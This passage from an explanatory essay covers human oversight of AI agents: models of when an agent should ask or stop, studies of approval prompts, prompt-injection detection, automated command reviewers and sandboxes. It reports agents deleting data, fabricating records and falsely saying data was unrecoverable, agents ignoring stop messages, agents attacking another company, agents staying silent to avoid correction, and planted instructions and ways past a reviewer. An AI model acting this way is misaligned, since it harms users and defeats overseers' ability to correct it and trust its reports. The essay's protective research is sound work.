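The failure disappears if both parties understand that the robot asks only when it knows the grasp is unsafe. A request then raises the operator's estimate from 30 to 100 percent. She expects a loss of 840 and stops the grasp, whatever she thought before. Her average result rises from +49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = +271, because she now loses only the 100 points for the request when the shelf is bad.

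The robot also has to consider whether the operator would want to stop. In Tong's model, it can't tell whether its operator would lose 840 from a grasp at a bad shelf or lose nothing, perhaps because the stock is scrap and the aisle is closed. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of having the first kind of operator, multiplied by 840, is more than 100, so the chance must be above about 12 percent. In the example it is 50 percent.

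An operator who starts out ignoring requests may change her mind over repeated rounds. If the robot keeps grasping at a bad shelf, she soon sees a toppled stack or a dropped item, which never happens at a sound shelf. This teaches her quickly but at great expense. With subtler evidence, she needs longer. Tong shows that the average number of grasps before she crosses the threshold lies between two limits:

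L ÷ η and (L + M) ÷ η

Here L is how far her belief has to move, η is the average evidence from a grasp, and M is the most evidence one grasp can provide, all measured in log odds. Suppose the only sign of a bad shelf is a wobble, which occurs in 20 percent of grasps at bad shelves and 10 percent at sound ones. Moving her estimate from 30 to 34 percent would take between 4 and 20 grasps on average.

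The robot can shorten this process by asking even while the operator still approves everything. Tong assumes that she understands the request too late to affect the current grasp, so she approves it and the stack probably falls. From the next round on, she knows that the shelf is bad and stops every grasp. If the next round counts 90 percent as much as the current one, asking is better than never asking if there is at least a 13 percent chance that she cares about the damage.

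However, Tong assumes that the operator knows the robot's rule for asking. In a real warehouse, someone has to teach it to her. The company could explain the rule in training, make warnings look different from routine requests, and tell operators what inspectors found after each warning. The robot could also send its measurement, such as "bracket bent by 6 millimetres", so she doesn't have to guess why it is asking. Garber and colleagues' result about sharing everything supports sending the measurement, provided she understands what it means.

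### Why doesn't the robot refuse?

Tong's robot can't refuse, because the model allows it only to go ahead or ask. The operator can stop it only if it asks. The accident results partly from these rules, which a designer could change.

Suppose we let the robot stop by itself, as it can in the off-switch games. Let v be the value of a grasp at a bad shelf to an operator who doesn't mind the damage, and keep the 50 percent chance that she is of this kind. When the robot knows that the shelf is bad, its options have these expected values:

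- **Go ahead:** 0.5 × (−840) + 0.5 × v = 0.5v − 420
- **Stop:** 0
- **Ask, if she understands the request as a warning:** 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × v − 100 = 0.5v − 100

Stopping is better than going ahead unless v is more than 840, and better than asking if v is less than 200. If v is 400, asking is worth 100 points more than stopping, because the robot would find out whether this operator wanted the item despite the damage. Asking is therefore useful when the operator's values could change the decision. If the shelf might fall on a person, hardly any acceptable preference would justify the grasp, so the robot should stop and report the bracket.

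Stopping also protects an operator who ignores requests. But if she still thinks the grasp is worth +49 and can restart the robot with one click, she will probably restart it. The robot therefore has to give its reason for stopping, and the company may want someone to inspect the shelf before anyone can override the stop.

Stopping must also be safe. A robot that stops while holding a heavy box in the air, or a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database, may create a new hazard. For tasks like these, the agent needs to check for problems before it starts or have a safe way to finish.

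### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

So far the robot has known that the shelf is bad, but sometimes an agent has no idea whether an action is safe, and it can't experiment if a mistake would be irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor to show it what she would do in the current situation.

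An agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe, so a low average rate of mistakes isn't good enough.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, without further assumptions about the mentor's behaviour, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the agent choose in the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most groups, and over a long enough time the wrong guesses add up.

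One proposed algorithm avoids this problem under certain conditions. The agent keeps a list of rules the mentor might be following. At occasional random times, it asks her what to do and gives less weight to rules that predicted the wrong action. Before acting on a rule, it also looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none close enough, it asks her.

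As time goes on, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe comes as close as one likes to the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks falls toward zero. This guarantee has several conditions:

- The mentor is available whenever the agent asks. She must also be safe herself, or matching her is worth little.
- An action that the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The loss in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
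- The agent knows a set of rules that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn from when mistakes are harmless.

The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. If one number describes each situation, the proven upper limit on the share of steps at which the agent asks for help falls by about 90 percent over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. If it takes ten numbers, the limit falls by only 28 percent. The agent may ask less often than the limit allows, but the proof does not guarantee this. Plaut and colleagues also left open whether an agent can learn to manage without help, and still perform well, when its actions permanently change the situations it will meet later.

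Even if every condition held, this method wouldn't solve the bracket problem. The agent becomes about as safe as its mentor, and a mentor who can't see the bend would approve the grasp. An agent should therefore say whether it is asking because it doesn't know what to do or because it has found a danger. If it doesn't know what to do, the operator should contribute her own judgment, but if it has found a danger, she should start from its evidence.

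### When the agent is mistaken or asks too often

Tong's robot always knows whether the shelf is bad. A real one would sometimes be wrong, and its false alarms would weaken its warnings. Suppose it asks about every bad shelf and also about a fraction f of the sound ones. After a request, the operator should stop the grasp only if:

q × 840 > (1 − q) × f × 430

If 30 percent of shelves are bad, she should act on requests until the robot also asks about 84 percent of the sound ones. If it asks about every sound shelf, she learns nothing from a request and is back to expecting +49, and the robot has added a 100-point penalty to every grasp. But if only 1 percent of shelves are bad, she should ignore requests once the robot asks about 2 percent of the sound ones.

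Missed hazards cause a different problem. Once the operator trusts the robot to warn her, she will also treat its silence as a sign that the shelf is sound. If the robot misses one bad shelf in ten and raises no false alarms, a shelf it doesn't flag still has about a 4 percent chance of being bad. That is much lower than 30 percent, but she now has less reason to look for herself.

Silence is even less informative about hazards that the designers left out of the agent's model. The robot in the example distinguishes sound shelves from bad ones but has no representation of a hollow floor. It would roll onto the weak spot without asking, and the operator might take its silence as reassurance. Plaut and colleagues' agent could do better if the floor looked unfamiliar, but a floor with a hollow that doesn't show at the surface looks like any other.

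### When the agent has aims of its own

In the main versions of these models, the agent and the human have the same goal, but real agents may have different goals from their overseers. If a company rewards its robot only for completed picks, the robot scores higher by staying silent about bad shelves. If the company only penalizes damage, the robot scores higher by reporting sound shelves as bad and avoiding the work. An operator who suspects either problem can't treat a request, or its absence, as reliable evidence of a shelf's condition.

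Overman and Bayati calculate how far their guarantee weakens when interests differ slightly. Suppose each party has private interests worth at most κ points per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A change from asking to going ahead that benefits the agent can then cost the human at most:

4κ ÷ (1 − γ)

With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 400 points. The actual loss may be much smaller, but a small difference at each step can add up to a large one over a long job.

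If the agent's aims differ greatly from the human's, the limit is too loose to be useful. Overman and Bayati designed their system for cooperative agents and describe it as a complement to methods for monitoring agents that might work against their overseers. In both their model and Tong's, the human can't intervene unless the agent asks, so an agent with a reason to avoid correction could never ask. The operator therefore needs a way to stop the robot without waiting for a request. The company also needs to find out what the robot doesn't report, for example by sending someone to inspect a random sample of the shelves where it reported nothing.

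## How well do people catch dangerous actions by software agents?

A robot's warning helps only if the operator reads it and understands the risk. For people who supervise software agents, warnings usually come as approval prompts, which ask for consent before the agent runs a command, sends a message or changes a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that major companies have independently developed similar systems. Two of them, Anthropic and Perplexity, name "approval fatigue" as a core weakness, because users who approve enough prompts stop looking at what they are approving.

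### What the agent and the user each perceive

An agent that writes code may read hundreds of files and the output of every command it runs. An agent that browses the web also reads text that a page's author has hidden from human visitors. The user typically sees only a summary or the next command the agent proposes. But she knows why she wants the job done, which files she couldn't replace and what she would consider going too far.

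Four common hazards fit the table from the warehouse example.

| | The user can perceive it | The user cannot perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can perceive it** | **Accidental deletion.** A command would erase the customer database, and the prompt names the database. | **Planted instructions.** Hidden text on a web page tells the agent to email the user's files to a stranger. |
| **The agent cannot perceive it** | **Exceeded permission.** The agent finds a password and uses it. Only the user knows that it was meant for another job. | **Harm built from harmless steps.** The user has forbidden the agent to share raw invoices. It copies them into a report, its memory drops the restriction, and the prompt mentions only sending the report. |

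In the last case, the user remembers the restriction, but only the agent has the contents of the report. If the agent still had the restriction in memory, it could detect the hazard by itself.

Deletion is also harder to spot than the table suggests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated versions of a program. The agent prepared to delete copies on a remote server, though the user may have meant only those on her own computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands and not their effects on files. For example, a routine-looking command to run a set-up script can do whatever the script contains. If the agent hasn't opened the script either, neither it nor the user knows what the command will do.

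In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads, and the agent may treat them as part of its task. When that happens, the agent has read the instructions but has not recognized them as a hazard.

### How often users approve, interrupt and switch prompts off

Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. The company first reported that users accepted 93 percent of the agent's approval prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 percent. However, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

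A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of commands. A manager interviewed for ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* suggests that people who approve 99 percent of an AI's proposals are probably rubber-stamping them, but they may also be careful reviewers with a good agent. To tell the difference, someone has to know which proposals were dangerous.

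Many users let agents act without reviewing each action. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which allows the agent to do almost anything. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a group of 16 people, of whom 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts and only 3 read them carefully.

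An Anthropic report, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also examined how these habits change with experience. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, this share rises above 40 percent among the most experienced users, and their rate of interrupting the agent rises from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users may be replacing step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in, which is sensible if they step in before the harm, but these rates don't show whether they do.

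AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports from the same study that Claude Code itself stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Such questions help when instructions are vague, but not when the agent has no reason to ask about a hazard.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect.

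According to Anthropic's figures, the testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls "auto mode", blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If the testers' errors had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. They caught 6, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. A person who checks as these testers did therefore adds almost no protection beyond the reviewer's.

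The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. This resembles the decline that Mackworth found in people watching for rare signals, although here the cause may be habit as much as fading attention.

The testers were not risking their own projects, so a developer protecting her own database might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less. And because the company doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, we can't tell whether they failed to read the commands or read them and rarely objected. Still, a detection rate of 13.6 percent is far too low for approval prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

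### When the danger isn't in the prompt

The commands in Anthropic's test were plainly dangerous. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied hazards that are much harder for users to notice. In their study, 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had corrupted through planted instructions, false memories or altered tools. Each participant did three of nine tasks. In one task, the participant asked an agent to pick the best job candidate, and a hidden note in a résumé changed the ranking.

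Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. The result depended on the warning that participants had received:

- 8.6 percent noticed something after a single notice at the start.
- 20 percent noticed with a reminder beside every answer.
- 25 percent noticed when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output.

Only 2.7 percent of participants correctly identified the attack. Technical expertise did not help. With the single notice, 6.8 percent of technical experts and 9.6 percent of other participants noticed something, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

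Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much either. Participants rated a corrupted medical report as the most serious case but noticed only 7.3 percent of those attacks. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1 percent of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid more attention when work was important or risky. They may well do so, but reading a polished report more closely won't reveal a sentence hidden in one of its sources. To find it, users would have to check the sources themselves, which is much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

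So users can't reasonably be solely responsible for detecting planted instructions. The agent's developer can screen incoming text and limit what the agent may do after reading it. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy, but three-quarters of participants remained unaware even with their interrupting alert.

### Showing the user what a step would complete

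Better prompts can help when the user has half of the information and the computer has the other half. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine.

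Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged six forbidden and six legitimate requests. Some requests were forbidden because of details visible in the action itself, such as the recipient, and others because of earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
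| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last prompt, for example, the volunteer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer then had to decide whether that broke the rule.

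Volunteers with more information were better at telling forbidden requests from legitimate ones. Their sensitivity (d′), a measure from signal detection theory that separates skill from caution, rises from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the consequence statement when calculated from the pooled percentages. They also refused more legitimate requests, so they may have become more cautious as well.

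Most of that gain came from giving volunteers the facts. The benefit of organizing those facts is less certain. After adjustment, volunteers with the consequence statement approved forbidden requests at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower than those with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests.

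The better prompt also takes about 17 seconds longer to judge than the short description. Someone who gets 100 prompts a day would spend nearly half an hour more on them, and may switch them off. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, which gave volunteers far more reason to look closely than users have in ordinary work.

Software can do some of this checking. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and checks the next action against the user's restriction. It detected 107 of 120 forbidden actions and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless ones. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 with its record of those steps and 16 without it. The tests were scripted, and the monitor did much worse when some of the agent's activity went unrecorded.

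### Checking finished work

Many users judge an agent's result without reviewing the individual steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct; in two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail; and in two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

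Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor who relied on reviewers to say when they were unsure would therefore have received few useful warnings.

Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence of whether a participant had fixed the silent defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects, and beginners fixed 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

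Visible failures made people check more carefully, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the pattern fits what Victor and colleagues saw on the Volvo test track, where experiencing one failure did not reliably prepare drivers for the next.

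Supervising an agent can still be safer than doing the task alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who used websites themselves with people who supervised a web agent. The supervisors avoided 10 of the 16 types of manipulative design on the sites, such as boxes ticked in advance, more often than people working alone, 4 equally often and 2 less often. For example, 80 percent of supervisors avoided bad default settings, compared with 33 percent of people working alone.

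But the supervisors reported noticing fewer of the designs. They paid attention mainly to the agent's chosen path and overlooked other products and tabs. They still often avoided the designs by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This kind of caution works only if the agent's mistake looks odd rather than like normal progress.

### Three incidents

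In July 2025, entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a product with a coding agent from Replit. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts that Lemkin had written key restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. It also made up 4,000 user records and wrongly reported that the lost data could not be recovered.

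Lemkin had told the agent before the deletion what it must not do. No step triggered a hard stop, so only the agent's software could have detected the deletion command in time. Lemkin could discover the loss only afterwards, and the agent's false report then made it harder for him to see that he could undo the damage. Replit could have prevented the deletion by giving the agent a copy of the data to work on.

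In another incident, Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue noticed while it was happening and told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she shut down the program by hand.

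Unlike Lemkin, Yue noticed the hazard while there was still email to save, but she had no way to stop the agent from where she was. Her messages were what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, because the agent could continue despite them. A stop button that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would not depend on how the agent interpreted a message.

In the third incident, no user was approving each step. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anyone who runs agents without step-by-step approval needs another way to notice within minutes or hours what the agents are doing to outsiders.

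### What each design asks the human to perceive

Developers can combine several safeguards, each of which requires something different from the user.

| Design | What the human has to perceive |
|---|---|
| Approval of every action | The danger in one command among many safe ones |
| Approval of risky actions only | The danger in the few commands that a rule or program selects |
| Automated reviewer | Nothing, unless the reviewer passes a decision to her |
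| Limits on access | Before the job starts, what the agent could damage |
| Reversible actions | That something has gone wrong, while she can still undo it |
| Review afterwards | Errors in the finished work or in a record of the steps |

Approving every action requires the most attention from users, but judging by Anthropic's testers, they pay little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval prevented damage.

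Asking for approval less often should help, provided the prompts arrive at the right moments. Plan approval is a good time to catch misunderstandings, which may be why users reject so many plans. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. It also notes that a request for approval made after an irreversible action is only a notification.

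### Letting another program review the commands

Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. The reviewer is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the reviewer's decision to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages so instructions planted in them don't reach the reviewer.

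The reviewer can block a dangerous action without seeing what caused it. If the agent follows a web page's instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer receives the command but not the page. It can still block the command because the user didn't ask for it. A separate program screens incoming text and warns the agent about suspicious passages.

In an earlier test on 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower.

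In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows how far her permission goes, so it is good to ask her before the agent takes a dangerous action she may not have agreed to.

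A filter also makes her task easier. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous. At the rates above, the reviewer would block about 8 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. If it sent all 48 to the user, one prompt in six would involve a dangerous command, instead of one in 1,000. She would probably catch a larger share of the dangerous commands, as people did in the luggage experiment when targets were more common. Claude Code uses this idea sparingly. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

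Evidence from real use also favours automated review, but weakly. In sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users chose their own settings, so people with riskier projects may have preferred manual approval.

Models themselves are getting better at resisting planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks 10 times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models with the automated reviewer on. Without it, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 5.83 percent with a similar reviewer and 19.03 percent without one. The attackers had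 prepared their attacks on an older Claude model, which could favour either company's newer models.

Attackers who study a particular reviewer can get past it more often. After the safety company Apollo Research found ways past Anthropic's reviewer, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of Apollo's attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sound only if those people review more carefully than the paid testers did.

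### Limits, undo and records

Limits on access work even when nobody notices the hazard. A sandbox, for instance, lets an agent change only certain files and contact only certain sites. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. The user sets the limits at the start of the job, when she can consider what the agent could damage without interrupting other work. If she sets them wrongly, though, nothing may alert her later.

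Narrower permissions offer a similar benefit. In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, users could permanently allow an action within a boundary, such as one folder or one company's email addresses. They granted lasting permission 3.5 times as often as people with an ordinary "Always Allow" button, but each permission covered much less.

Limits on an agent also have to work the way they appear to. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With Claude's chatbot set to "Needs approval", the agent sometimes acted without asking, for instance when it created a draft email. A user who relies on such a setting may expect a chance to object, but when the agent doesn't ask, she doesn't get the information she needs to carry out the duty she believes she has.

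Making actions reversible gives the user more time to catch mistakes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, so that a mistaken deletion doesn't cause a permanent loss. Lemkin's data was recoverable, but he first had to discover that the agent's report was false. An undo function should therefore be separate from the agent and visible to the user. It can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so actions that send or reveal information still need a check beforehand.

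Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards has the same limitation, and it isn't easy, as the programmers who missed silent defects show. A full record contains the evidence, but few people will read it. Researchers are testing whether software can pick out the important parts. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark in which automated monitors have to find consequential choices that an agent did not show its user, and locate the evidence so that the user can check it. One example of such a choice is an assumption the agent made when the instructions were incomplete.

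Summaries need checking too. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a new way of presenting an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already divides some of this work between providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, and deployers, the organizations that use them. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They build some oversight measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, and identify others for the deployer to carry out.

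For an agent that screens job applications, the provider might build in a filter for hidden text and a way to stop the agent immediately. The deployer might give recruiters enough time to compare rankings with the original résumés. Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that a general reminder will not be enough.

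Article 14 does not cover most general coding assistants, because the Act classifies a system as high-risk by its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or by its role in a regulated product. According to the National Law Review, the postponed duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as machinery.

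Huang objects that Article 14 never specifies the level at which people must oversee a system. A provider could ask for approval of each command and claim to have met the requirement, even though a series of approved commands may produce a result that nobody approved. The word "effectively" gives regulators some grounds to reject that claim. They could ask the provider to mix a known number of dangerous requests into its approval prompts, test the prompts on the people who will use them, and report how many of the dangerous requests those people catch.
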